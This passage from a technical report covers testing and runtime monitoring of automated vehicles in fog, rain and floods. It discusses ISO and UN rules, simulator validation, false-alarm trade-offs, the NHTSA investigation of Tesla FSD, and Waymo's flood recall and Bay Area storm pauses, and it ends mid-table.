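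A newer project, ISO 26846, addresses weather directly. The proposal for ISO's *Road vehicles — Perception sensor under adverse weather conditions — Part 1* explains that test sites and manufacturers use their own methods, so they can't compare sensors effectively. Part 1 is to define and classify adverse weather, such as heavy rain, fog, snow, haze and sun glare, and specify how to measure it. ISO's *Road vehicles — Perception sensor under adverse weather conditions — Part 2* (2026) covers only performance indicators and test methods for rain and fog. ISO began work on both parts on 18 August 2026, so a developer can't yet test to either.

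ISO's *Road vehicles — Sensors for automated driving under adverse weather conditions* (2024) sets out tests of how well a cleaning system removes mud, frost, snow or rain from a sensor's front surface. The tests don't measure whether the sensor can then detect anything.

### How a simulator earns trust

To trust a simulated fog test, engineers have to compare it with real measurements at several levels.

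- **Sensor.** They record a target in fog of known density, recreate the scene in the simulator, and compare the contrast of the images or the number of lidar points.
- **Perception.** They run the same recognition software on the real and simulated data and compare the distances at which it detects the target.
- **Vehicle.** They compare when the car brakes and where it stops.

Agreement at one level doesn't guarantee agreement at the next. Two images may look alike to an engineer but produce different results in the recognition software. A simulated car may stop in the right place because it detects the target too early but brakes too gently. Adding artificial fog to recorded images, as corruption benchmarks do, does not test the vehicle level.

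Engineers can then use the measured difference to set a safety margin. Suppose they recreate 20 real fog runs, and the simulated car detects the target 4 metres further away than the real one on average, with a standard deviation of 3 metres. If the real car must detect a target at 80 metres, the simulated car should detect it at 90, which allows 4 metres for the average error and 6 metres for two standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this margin is enough in about 98 per cent of cases. The margin applies only to conditions like those in the 20 runs, and engineers should not use the same runs to tune the simulator.

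Errors in the real measurements limit how well engineers can validate a simulator against them. CARISSMA's 50 mm/h setting, for example, corresponds to real rain of about 31 mm/h. If engineers compared recordings made at that setting with simulated rain at 50 mm/h, an accurate simulator would appear to overstate the effects of rain, and they might adjust it until it understated them.

The United Nations has made this kind of checking part of its rules for automated driving systems. Its vehicle regulation forum adopted the rules in June 2026, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*. The proposal for the global regulation, *ADS* (2026), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires virtual, track and real-world testing. Another UNECE proposal from June 2026 requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation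 toolchain, meaning the set of models and software behind the results, and to identify its limitations.

According to Elliot London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft rules also require manufacturers to document the toolchain's assumptions, sources of uncertainty and estimated numerical errors, and to explain any differences between simulated and real results. For a fog model, an assumption might be that the fog is equally dense everywhere. A numerical error might appear as a 1-metre change in detection distance when engineers double the number of simulated light rays.

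According to London, the rules set no fixed level of accuracy but call for quality in proportion to the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells simulators and benefits if manufacturers buy more detailed ones. The company validated its simulated fog against theoretical data, and its camera model against both theory and experiments. Comparison with theory can show that software solves the equations correctly, but measurements are needed to check that the equations describe a foggy road.

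A toolchain's stated limits also restrict which tests an assessor can run with it. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lets assessors vary the environmental conditions up to the edge of the ODD, and consider behaviour outside it, if the toolchain can support the test. A developer whose ODD ends at an MOR of 100 metres should therefore also validate the simulator in thicker fog, so that assessors can use it to check what happens when the car leaves its ODD.

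Work on extending virtual testing to other vehicle regulations is unfinished. After a workshop in May 2026, UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* listed uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the points that still needed agreement.

### A test plan for heavy fog at 80 km/h

Suppose the ODD contains this limit: "We allow speeds up to 80 km/h in fog with an MOR of at least 100 metres, including on wet roads." With the wet-road figures used earlier, the car needs 73 metres to stop. The plan adds a margin of 7 metres and sets two pass criteria for each full run:

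- the car detects a dark, stationary car at 80 metres or more
- it stops at least 5 metres short of it

The plan divides the work as follows. All the quantities are illustrative.

| Setting | Amount | Purpose | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 5,000 runs | Vary fog, light, bends, road grip and targets | Detection at 90 m or more within the limit; stop at least 5 m short |
| Fog chamber, 30 m | 100 runs | Check sensor signals, backscatter and droplets on covers | Signals match the simulator within its stated error |
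| Wet track, clear air | 30 runs | Test braking alone, with software hiding the target until 80 m | Stop at least 5 m short |
| Closed track, natural fog | 60 runs over at least 10 foggy days | Test the whole car at 80 km/h | Detection at 80 m or more; stop at least 5 m short, every time |
| Public road, natural fog | 2,000 km with a safety driver | Look for surprises in ordinary traffic | No unexplained late detections |

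Engineers have to measure the fog between the test car and the target during every track run. At the required limit, a meteorological optical range (MOR) of 100 metres, a dark car 80 metres away keeps about 9 per cent of its contrast with the background. At an MOR of 150 metres it keeps about 20 per cent, which makes the run too easy to count. A pass at an MOR of 90 metres counts because the fog was thicker than required, but a failure would have to be repeated in slightly thinner fog, because the test car might still pass at 100 metres.

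If all 60 natural-fog runs succeed and are independent, the failure rate in such encounters is below about 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If one fails, the engineers should find the cause before they consider more runs. A plan that allowed for one failure from the start would need 93 runs to support the same claim.

A 5 per cent failure rate may still be too high. The earlier heavy-rain example allowed only 1 per cent, and demonstrating that took about 300 encounters without a failure. Waiting for enough natural fog to stage that many could take years. The 5,000 simulated runs can help to supply the missing evidence, but they all use the same model. If that model misrepresents fog at 80 metres, all the runs may be wrong in the same way.

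### Passing in the chamber and failing outdoors

Suppose a lidar-based system detects the dark car from 30 metres away in all 100 chamber runs, in fog with a meteorological optical range (MOR) of 100 metres. On the foggy track, it doesn't detect the same car until it is 60 metres away, and it brakes but still hits the car at about 36 km/h.

In the chamber, the lidar's light travels through 60 metres of fog, there and back. For a target 80 metres away, it travels through 160 metres. The extra 100 metres of fog reduces the returning light by a factor of 20, and the greater distance spreads it out by a further factor of about 7, so the lidar has to detect a signal about 140 times weaker than in the chamber.

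To check this explanation, the engineers can put the target 30 metres from the car in the natural fog. If the lidar detects it as well as it did in the chamber, distance is the likely cause. If it doesn't, the two fogs probably affect the lidar differently, perhaps because their droplets differ in size or because natural fog drifts in patches. The simulator's fog model would then need correcting, since the engineers checked it against the chamber.

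The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If a sensor fails in unrealistically fine artificial rain, the developer may filter out weak lidar returns, assuming they come from raindrops. The system then passes on the rig, where the target is close and its returns are strong. Outdoors, the new filter can also remove the weak returns from a distant stopped car.

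## Detecting on board that the vehicle is leaving its limits

Suppose a car is allowed to drive itself in fog only when the meteorological optical range (MOR) is at least 100 metres. The car has to detect thicker fog without human help, because a Level 3 driver may be reading and a Level 4 car may be empty. Developers use a runtime monitor for this. This software checks conditions and the car's own perception during the drive and triggers a response, such as slowing down or handing over control.

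### The weather limit and the quality of perception

A monitor can check whether the weather is outside the operational design domain (ODD), or whether the car can still perceive the road well enough for its speed. The two checks often give the same result, but not always.

| | Perception good enough | Perception too poor |
|---|---|---|
| **Weather within the ODD** | Carry on | The ODD allows low sun, but glare hides a stopped car. Slow down or hand over, and correct the ODD later |
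| **Weather outside the ODD** | The MOR is 90 m, but the lidar still detects cars in time. Hand over without hurrying | Dense fog hides the road. Brake at once and hand over |

United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, lets a driver activate the system only if environmental conditions allow it to operate. If conditions no longer allow this, the system must normally issue a transition demand immediately. The regulation also requires the system to detect and compensate for conditions that shorten its detection range.

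Detecting that the vehicle has left its ODD and detecting that its perception has degraded require separate evidence. Even if a rain classifier is right 99 per cent of the time, a developer still doesn't know whether the camera can see a grey car through the rain. And if a perception monitor raises no alert in a cloudburst because the sensors are still working well enough, the car may be driving outside its ODD without any warning.

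Deriving the ODD from the system's performance can bring the two closer. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) derives a human-readable ODD from the conditions under which an object detector worked reliably on a training dataset. Such an ODD still can't cover conditions that are missing from the data.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) breaks the argument about an ODD exit into separate claims: that the system classifies each condition correctly, recognises from those classifications that the car is outside its ODD, and then carries out the minimal risk manoeuvre. The paper suggests checking the first claim in service by tracking how often the system fails to detect snowfall. This requires an independent record of the snow, since a car that missed it will have logged clear weather.

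### Measuring rain, light and water on the road

A typical rain sensor shines infrared light into the windscreen at an angle that makes dry glass reflect it back to a detector. Where a drop sits on the glass, some of the light escapes and the detector receives less. The sensor therefore measures water on the windscreen, which is only loosely related to rainfall in millimetres per hour. At 100 km/h, an upright surface catches about four times as much water from a shower of 2 mm drops as the same area of ground, so the software has to correct for speed. Spray from a lorry can also produce a high reading after the rain has stopped.

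A light sensor can distinguish day from night. To detect glare, the software can calculate the sun's angle, but it also has to check the camera image for overexposed areas, because a cloud or a building may be hiding the sun.

Water absorbs some infrared wavelengths more strongly than others, so a road-wetness sensor can compare the light reflected by the road at two wavelengths to estimate whether the surface is dry, wet or icy. The sensor usually covers only a small patch close to the car, so it gives little warning of a flooded dip. Grip is harder to measure because the car can't tell how much is available until the tyres start to slip.

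### Signs of bad weather in the sensor data

Fog reduces contrast with distance in the same way that it dims a beam. If two identical lane markings lie at distances x₁ and x₂, and the camera records contrasts C₁ and C₂ between the paint and the road, the extinction coefficient is

σ = ln(C₁ / C₂) / (x₂ − x₁)

If the markings are 20 and 50 metres away and the far one has 41 per cent of the contrast of the near one, σ is 0.03 per metre and the MOR is about 100 metres. This method needs daylight, uniform fog and paint in the same condition on both markings. If wear had reduced the far marking's contrast by 10 per cent, the calculation would give an MOR of 89 metres, and the car would falsely report an ODD exit.

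In fog, backscatter creates a haze of lidar points close to the car, while points from the road further ahead disappear. Exhaust fumes and dust can look similar. A wet road also returns fewer points, because it reflects much of the laser light away from the sensor. A car that detects such a loss can rely more on another sensor. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) applies this to localisation, which means working out where the car is.

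The car can also record how far away other vehicles are when it first detects them. If this distance has averaged 180 metres and the last ten vehicles appeared at 90, something has halved the detection range. An empty road provides no data, and the record omits vehicles the car never detected, so it tends to overstate the range. Regulation No. 157 gives the example of a self-check confirming that the system has detected an object at or beyond its declared range at least once since the vehicle started. A car that passes this check in clear air may drive into fog an hour later, and the check would not reveal the loss of range.

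Blockage is often easier to spot. If part of the image stays the same while the rest changes, there is probably mud on the lens. A film of water blurs the whole image and can look like fog, but a wiper can remove it.

The vehicle can also check two sensors against each other. If the radar tracks a car at 90 metres and the camera reports an empty lane, one of them is wrong, and the vehicle should slow down while it finds out which. This works only if the sensors fail at different times. If heavy rain prevents both from detecting the car, both report an empty lane and the vehicle finds no conflict.

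### Signs in the recognition software

Recognition software attaches a confidence score to each object it reports. Engineers can also run several models on the same image and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. In the stop-sign simulations by Vassilev and colleagues, the five models' average confidence fluctuated in the difficult scenarios, and their scores spread further apart.

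Confidence scores are less useful for an object that the software has missed completely, because there may be no score for it. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested whether low confidence could identify the moments when a lidar system overlooked a road user. They used AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a random failure as riskier than a random success. Guessing scores 0.5, and confidence scored 0.436. They think this is because misses are more common in crowded scenes, where the system is likely to have high confidence in at least one object.

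An out-of-distribution detector looks for images that differ from the training data, but unfamiliar scenes aren't always difficult. Snow on the fields beside a clear, dry road may be new to the software without hiding any cars, while a half-hidden pedestrian on a sunny day is familiar and easy to miss. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, therefore trained their monitor on the object detector's failures. It compares the object detector's internal data with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and raises an alarm when the two diverge.

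### How often recent monitors are wrong

The *TRIM* monitor also learns from failures. It takes simple statistics, such as averages and maxima, from inside a lidar detector and looks for patterns over several frames. A frame counts as a failure if the detector misses any road user in a corridor 11 metres wide and 50 metres long ahead of the car. Of 6,019 test frames from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, 918 were failures. The last column of the table follows from these counts.

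| Failures caught | False alarms, as a share of good frames | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% |

At the monitor's 90 per cent setting, only 20 per cent of frames with an alarm contained a missed road user, compared with 15 per cent of all frames. To catch 99 per cent of failures, every version of the monitor had to raise an alarm in more than nine out of ten good frames.

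Using several frames helped a little, raising the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704 and cutting the false-alarm rate at the 95 per cent setting from 81.8 to 75.9 per cent. A slightly weaker version predicted failures 1.5 seconds ahead almost as well as it detected current ones, with an AUROC of 0.687 instead of 0.692, although some of the predicted failures may have been existing ones that continued. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a lightweight supporting signal, not a standalone safety mechanism. They did not report separate results for rain or darkness.

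Zimmermann and colleagues used their monitor to reject images in which the camera software had probably missed someone. Without the monitor, the software found 64.3 per cent of the people in ordinary photographs. With the monitor set to a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, it found 84.5 per cent of those in the images that remained. For images of rain, snow and fog, it found 71.4 per cent of the people in the remaining images, so it still missed more than a quarter. The best out-of-distribution method they list reached 68.3 per cent. The 5 per cent rate comes from ordinary photographs, and the monitor may raise false alarms more often in fog.

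A developer can instead make the object detector more cautious in bad weather by accepting detections with lower confidence. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) set a separate confidence threshold for each condition so that the detector missed no more than 20 per cent of objects on average. In real images of fog, rain, snow and sand, this produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false objects per image. In night images from another dataset, it produced between 43 and 117. A car can't brake for that many false objects, so one relying on a camera with this detector would need to slow down at night or use another sensor as well.

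This method also requires the car to detect which condition it is in, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not isolate fog. Common datasets are of limited use for training better ones. In nuScenes, the only sign of rain is the word "rain" in a scene's description. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) points out that this gives no intensity and does not separate falling rain from a wet road. A monitor trained on such labels could learn to recognise rainy scenes, but nobody could use the labels to check whether it detects when rain exceeds a limit of 2.5 mm/h.

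### Setting the alarm

Every measurement has some error, so an alarm set at the limit will be late about half the time. If the car's estimate of the meteorological optical range (MOR) has a standard deviation of 10 metres and the true value falls to the limit of 100 metres, an alarm set at 100 has a 50 per cent chance of sounding, and one set at 116 has about a 95 per cent chance. The higher setting also triggers the alarm in about 8 per cent of measurements when the true MOR is 130 metres and the car could have continued.

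The right balance depends on the cost of each error. Taylor and colleagues use a number λ, the number of false alarms that a user would accept to avoid one miss, to decide which detected objects to keep. The same reasoning works for a warning. If p is the probability that conditions are unsafe, staying silent has an expected cost of λp, and warning has an expected cost of 1 − p. The car should warn when λp is at least 1 − p, which gives

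p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

A developer who considers a missed ODD exit as bad as 99 needless handovers should have the car hand over at a probability of 1 per cent. In the *TRIM* test data, where the average risk of a miss was 15 per cent, such a car would probably request a handover almost all the time. Slowing down by 10 km/h is much less disruptive than a handover, so the developer can use a higher λ for it and trigger it sooner. A weak monitor can therefore still be useful for adjusting speed.

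Needless handovers have their own dangers, because drivers may take over in a hurry or learn to ignore the warning. Even a small error rate can produce many false alarms. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so if 0.1 per cent of them were independent false alarms, the driver would get 36 an hour.

Regulation No. 157 makes false alarms even more disruptive. Once a transition demand has started, it ends only when the system is deactivated or the minimum risk manoeuvre begins, so the car can't withdraw it when a patch of spray clears. If the driver is asleep, the car will stop, and the driver can't reactivate the system until they restart the engine.

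Developers can filter out brief errors by waiting for several readings to agree, but at 130 km/h the car travels 108 metres during a three-second wait. They can also use hysteresis, setting different thresholds for leaving and returning. For example, the car might hand control to the driver when the MOR falls below 116 metres and offer to drive again only after it has stayed above 150 metres for two minutes. With a single threshold at 116 metres, fog that varied between 110 and 120 metres would switch the system between available and unavailable every few seconds.

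### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

If the driver does not respond to a transition demand, the system must normally wait at least ten seconds from the start of the demand before it begins the minimum risk manoeuvre. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car travels 361 metres in those ten seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s², the normal upper limit for the manoeuvre, takes another 163 metres.

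Suppose the camera first recognises a fog bank when it is 100 metres away, and the car keeps its speed during the ten seconds.

| Time | Position | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100 m before the fog | Transition demand starts |
| 2.8 s | Edge of the fog | Driver may still be looking up |
| 4 s | 44 m inside | Latest time for the system to make the warning more urgent |
| 10 s | 261 m inside | Minimum risk manoeuvre can begin |
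| 19 s | 424 m inside | Car stops |

The driver gets less than three seconds' notice before reaching the fog, instead of ten. Even the 150-metre detection range required at this speed would give only 4.2 seconds' notice. Ten seconds may also be too short, since Becker and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 to 15 seconds for a driver takeover.

The regulation allows for this by requiring a transition demand for unplanned events, such as bad weather, only once the car detects them. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody takes over. With these figures, that is 524 metres ahead of it.

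Some of these provisions may change. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working party reviewed proposed amendments to 11 vehicle regulations, including No. 157, in January 2026 as part of work to adapt them to automated driving systems.

### Forecasts, lower speeds and driving on

Information from outside the car can provide the missing warning distance. A roadside visibility sensor, or another car that has just entered the fog, could send a warning 2 kilometres ahead, which gives 55 seconds at 130 km/h. The car could then treat the fog like a planned event. A regional forecast is less precise. If it predicts fog in a valley between 5 and 8 a.m., that is a reason not to activate the system there during those hours, even though much of the valley may be clear. The operator of a driverless fleet can use the same forecast to suspend service.

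Without a warning, the car can slow down while the driver is responding, as the regulation permits. If it reacts in half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s², it enters the fog at about 92 km/h instead of 130. That is nearly slow enough if the car can detect obstacles at 80 metres, where the wet-road limit is 84 km/h. But if dense fog cuts the detection distance to 25 metres, the limit is 44 km/h, and the car has to brake for another 62 metres to reach it. Over that distance, it might not be able to stop for an obstacle. Hard braking at the edge of a fog bank also increases the risk that another vehicle will hit it from behind.

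To give ten seconds' notice within 100 metres, the car could be travelling at no more than 36 km/h when it detected the fog. No motorway system could reasonably drive that slowly on every clear evening, so the car will sometimes have to continue into conditions outside its ODD.

The regulation requires the system to keep operating during the transition phase, and the developer needs evidence that it can do so safely. The developer can set the written limit well inside the tested capability, for example at an MOR of 150 metres for a car tested down to 60. If the fog thickens gradually, the car then has time to hand over before its perception becomes inadequate. At the sharp edge of a dense fog bank, visibility can fall below both values at once, and the car's speed at that point matters most.

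### The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver assistance system, so the UN rules on transition demands don't apply to it. But the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating how well FSD detects that its cameras no longer have a clear view.

NHTSA opened the case on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. This first phase, PE24031, covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

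On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers nine crashes and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA also narrowed its focus. In 2024 the alleged problem was that the system did not react appropriately to poor visibility. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the new analysis, describes it as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

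Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and it developed a "degradation detection system" as part of that change. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only just before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions with missing or late warnings. In each of these crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

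Tesla started work on an update to the system on 28 June 2024, the day after it told NHTSA about a fatal crash that had happened in November 2023. According to Tesla, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and planned to analyse six more recent incidents. NHTSA also believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes.

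NHTSA has not concluded that the cars have a defect, and no one can calculate a crash rate from nine crashes without knowing how far FSD has driven in glare, fog and dust. The cases show why a warning matters even when a driver is supposed to be watching, because an attentive driver who sees the fog still can't tell that the camera has lost the car ahead.

In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, the agency asks Tesla for the figures needed to work out a time budget:

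- the maximum distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare
- the time from when an obscured area comes into view until the system recognises it
- the time from detection to any alert, and from the alert to disengagement
- the conditions that the system can't recognise

The agency also wants counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of the monitor. It asks whether changes to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility also changed the number of misses. It also asks about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Without the chime, false alarms may annoy drivers less, but drivers are also less likely to notice correct alarms.

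Tesla has publicly presented FSD as able to handle bad weather. In April 2025 the company announced a "direct photon-counting" capability, which it said eliminates camera degradation from glare, according to the document in which NHTSA closed the first phase. The July letter quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post that said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. It also quotes a Tesla post saying FSD could drive in whiteout conditions. A footnote on Tesla's website states that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. NHTSA asked Tesla whether each example was accurate and whether it implied more capability than the system has.

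If FSD has no weather limit, as these posts suggest, its monitor has to determine whether the cameras can still see, rather than just compare visibility in fog with a specified limit. Without radar, it has no second type of sensor to check the cameras against.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. By early December there was no public sign of a reply, a recall or an end to the investigation.

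## Restricting and suspending a driverless fleet in bad weather

When a driverless taxi meets flood water or thick fog, nobody on board can respond to a transition demand and take over. The car has to handle the situation itself, and its operator has to keep it away from situations it can't handle.

The operator decides whether to accept each trip, then has to keep checking the weather until the car has parked, because conditions can change during a 40-minute journey. One storm can also take hundreds of cars outside their operational design domain (ODD) within the same hour.

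### From the forecast to the depot

Forecasts give the longest warning but cover wide areas, and the weather at the nearest station may differ from the weather at the car. Waymo (2022) gave the example of a station on Mount Umunhum, south of San Francisco, which can't observe the fog below because it stands at 3,553 feet (1,083 metres), above most of the region's clouds. Waymo therefore also uses its cars as moving weather stations that share their readings with the rest of the fleet in the city. This covers only streets where its cars are driving, and the first car to reach a flood gets no warning from the others.

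An operator can use a forecast and live readings to close part of the service area. It might remove a low-lying underpass from the cars' maps for a day and keep serving the rest of the city. Records of past floods show which roads to close, but a blocked drain can flood a street that has never flooded before.

Lower speeds help in fog and on wet roads but do less to protect against flood water, since a car can still drive into deep water at 20 km/h. Slower cars also take longer to finish their trips, so more of them are still on the road when a storm arrives.

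Refusing new trips reduces the number of cars on the road without disturbing current passengers, but the operator has to do it early. If the last passenger gets out 40 minutes after the last booking, and the drive to the depot takes up to 30 minutes, bookings have to stop at least 70 minutes before the streets flood. A sensor that detects water 50 metres ahead can't provide that much warning.

The operator then sends the empty cars back to a depot or to parking on high ground. If the roads back are already jammed, parking on the nearest suitable street may be safer than a long drive. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025, and that the number of dead traffic lights contributed to gridlock across the city. A storm that brings down power lines could cause the same problem, though Waymo doesn't attribute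 that outage to the weather.

### When stopping is dangerous

If all of this fails, the car has to stop where it is or close by. That counts as a minimal risk condition only if the place is reasonably safe.

In a flood, the water may keep rising. If a car stops in 10 cm of water that rises by 1 cm a minute, and 30 cm is enough to float it, someone has 20 minutes to move it. A passenger has to either wait inside or wade out.

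If a driverless car stops in a traffic lane, another vehicle may hit it from behind, and a queue forms. Suppose 1,200 vehicles an hour use a street with two open lanes, and the stopped car leaves room for only 900. After half an hour, 150 vehicles are waiting in a queue about a kilometre long, and an ambulance could be among them. In July 2026 NHTSA warned robotaxi companies to keep their cars from blocking first responders and wanted changes by the end of the month (KPRC AM 950, *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies*, 2026).

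Remote staff can help a stopped car, but a storm produces many requests at once. If 200 cars request help at the same time and 20 staff take three minutes per request, the last car gets its answer after half an hour. Before the storm begins, an operator can reduce the risk from such delays by barring its cars from streets that have nowhere safe to stop.

### Waymo's account of its own preparation

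Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, described its approach to weather in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (27 October 2025). By the company's own account, its cars already handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and it is applying the same four-step method to snow.

1. Engineers study the range of conditions, from a light dusting to a whiteout. Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada.
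2. They design one system for all cities. It combines cameras, radar and lidar, cleans and heats its sensors, and distinguishes snow, slush and ice from normal road. When it detects low grip, it changes its speed, acceleration and braking.
3. They validate the system on real roads, on closed courses and in simulation. The closed courses are for extreme events such as losing traction on ice, and the simulator is for rare ones such as heavy snow in New Orleans.
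4. Waymo opens a service with guidelines on when the cars may operate in local conditions.

These steps cover the main kinds of test, but the account includes no rainfall or visibility limits, pass criteria or failure rates. The snow mileage is also statistically small. Even if Waymo had driven 50,000 miles (80,000 km) in snow without a hazardous event, the zero-event formula would put the rate of such events only below about 37 per million kilometres, at 95 per cent confidence.

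The account describes snow and ice on the road in detail but does not mention flooded roads, which caused a recall six months later.

### Recall 26E026

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood, in San Antonio, Texas, swept the car away but injured no one, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

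On the same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and in places where flooding was more likely on faster roads. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The recall covered 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation automated driving systems. Waymo owned all the affected vehicles and had applied the restrictions to every one on 20 April.

In SOTIF terms, the flooded lane was the triggering condition, and the failure came after detection. The car would have passed a test that checked only whether its sensors could detect water. To expose the problem, the test also had to require the car to stop before reaching the water. Stopping from 40 mph on a wet road takes about 49 metres, with the reaction time and braking assumed earlier. Waymo's report does not give the distance at which the car detected the flood.

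The report also does not give the cause, so the functional insufficiency could be of either kind. The rules may have let the car slow down rather than stop for possible flood water on faster roads, perhaps because stopping there risks a collision from behind, which would be an insufficiency of specification. Or the rules may have required a stop for deep water, but the software judged the water shallow enough to drive through. That would be a performance insufficiency, which a better rule would not fix.

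The depth of water on a road is hard to judge from above the surface, and a driverless car can also stop for water it could have crossed. In early May a Waymo stalled because of water on a road in Austin, while human drivers in the next lane got through without difficulty, according to witnesses cited by Traffic Technology Today.

Electrek (2026) described the recall as a software fix sent over the air, but at that stage Waymo had only tightened its weather-related controls and changed the maps. Its report stated that the final remedy was still in development. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), noted that Waymo had not supplied a remedy and required an amended report. Waymo does not appear to have published a final remedy by early December. For a separate recall over freeway construction zones, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall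 Report 26E035* (2026) described finished software changes, and the company began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The interim restrictions make a car less likely to reach a flooded road, but they don't change how it responds to one. If they prevented 90 per cent of encounters, a car in the remaining 10 per cent could still slow down and drive into the water.

On 20 May, a month after the restrictions took effect, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. The restrictions targeted faster roads and may not have covered this one, whose speed limit TTNews does not give.

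By the next day Waymo had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. Quartz (2026) reported that the Dallas and Houston pauses were a precaution ahead of forecast storms. Waymo suspended its freeway routes at the same time, but because of construction zones.

### The Bay Area storms of November 2026

Heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco on the morning of Wednesday 18 November. On Oak Street, water spouted from manholes and covered two lanes. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that a Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few passable lanes. The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents, lists another disabled car at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street in its entry *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026).

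The car on Oak Street stopped before the water, unlike the San Antonio car, but it still made the traffic worse. Requiring a car only to stop for flood water is therefore not enough. The car also needs to stop early enough to turn off or pull over, or the operator has to keep it off the street.

At about 11 a.m. Waymo suspended service in San Francisco, on the Peninsula and in the South Bay. The company said it had tracked the storm for hours and reduced the fleet before stopping completely (Focal News, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets*, 2026). Its app told passengers that the cars would return when road conditions improved and the forecast was clear. Waymo's staff were also in contact with city emergency managers about when to resume. Reducing the fleet probably limited the number of cars that got stuck, but some got stuck before the full suspension.

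Service was still suspended at 3 p.m. It had presumably resumed by Sunday 22 November, when Waymo announced another pause, but the reports do not give the day it resumed.

The new pause began at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, before the expected storm. Waymo cited forecasts of severe rain, exceptionally high tides and public safety advisories, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The company called the pause proactive. Mayor Daniel Lurie said that Waymo had agreed to it and that the city appreciated the decision, according to St. Clair's *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (2026). Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026) reported that the pause would continue indefinitely, and its end date remains unclear.

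Lurie also advised residents to use Monday for errands and holiday travel. The tides were due to peak on Tuesday and Wednesday, so Waymo may have stopped a day before the worst conditions. But forecasters expected some flooding at high tide from Monday, and stopping early left time to park the cars.

KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reported that Waymo had paused its Bay Area service during an earlier storm, on 25 December 2025, because of a flash flood warning. Service resumed the same day, according to Guessing Headlights' *Another Week, Another Pause*. That pause was shorter, but a warning issued in the morning gives an operator less time to clear the streets than a forecast the day before.

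California had also barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 17 November because its cars had entered construction zones and one had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles later that month over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. The weather pauses, by contrast, were Waymo's own decisions and also covered ordinary streets.

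### Measuring a weather policy

The Capri project's off-road trial in London had numerical limits for wind and rain. An observer with wind and rain gauges could have roughly checked whether its vehicles ran outside those limits or stayed parked within them. Waymo's all-weather account gives no such limits, so outsiders can't use it to make the same check. A small trial in a park is much simpler than a taxi service across several cities, though, and even Capri gave no number for the depth of standing water.

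Four measures would make it easier to compare fleets.

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missed ODD exits | Hours that cars spend in service outside their weather limits | Looks good if the limits are vague or the cars fail to detect the weather |
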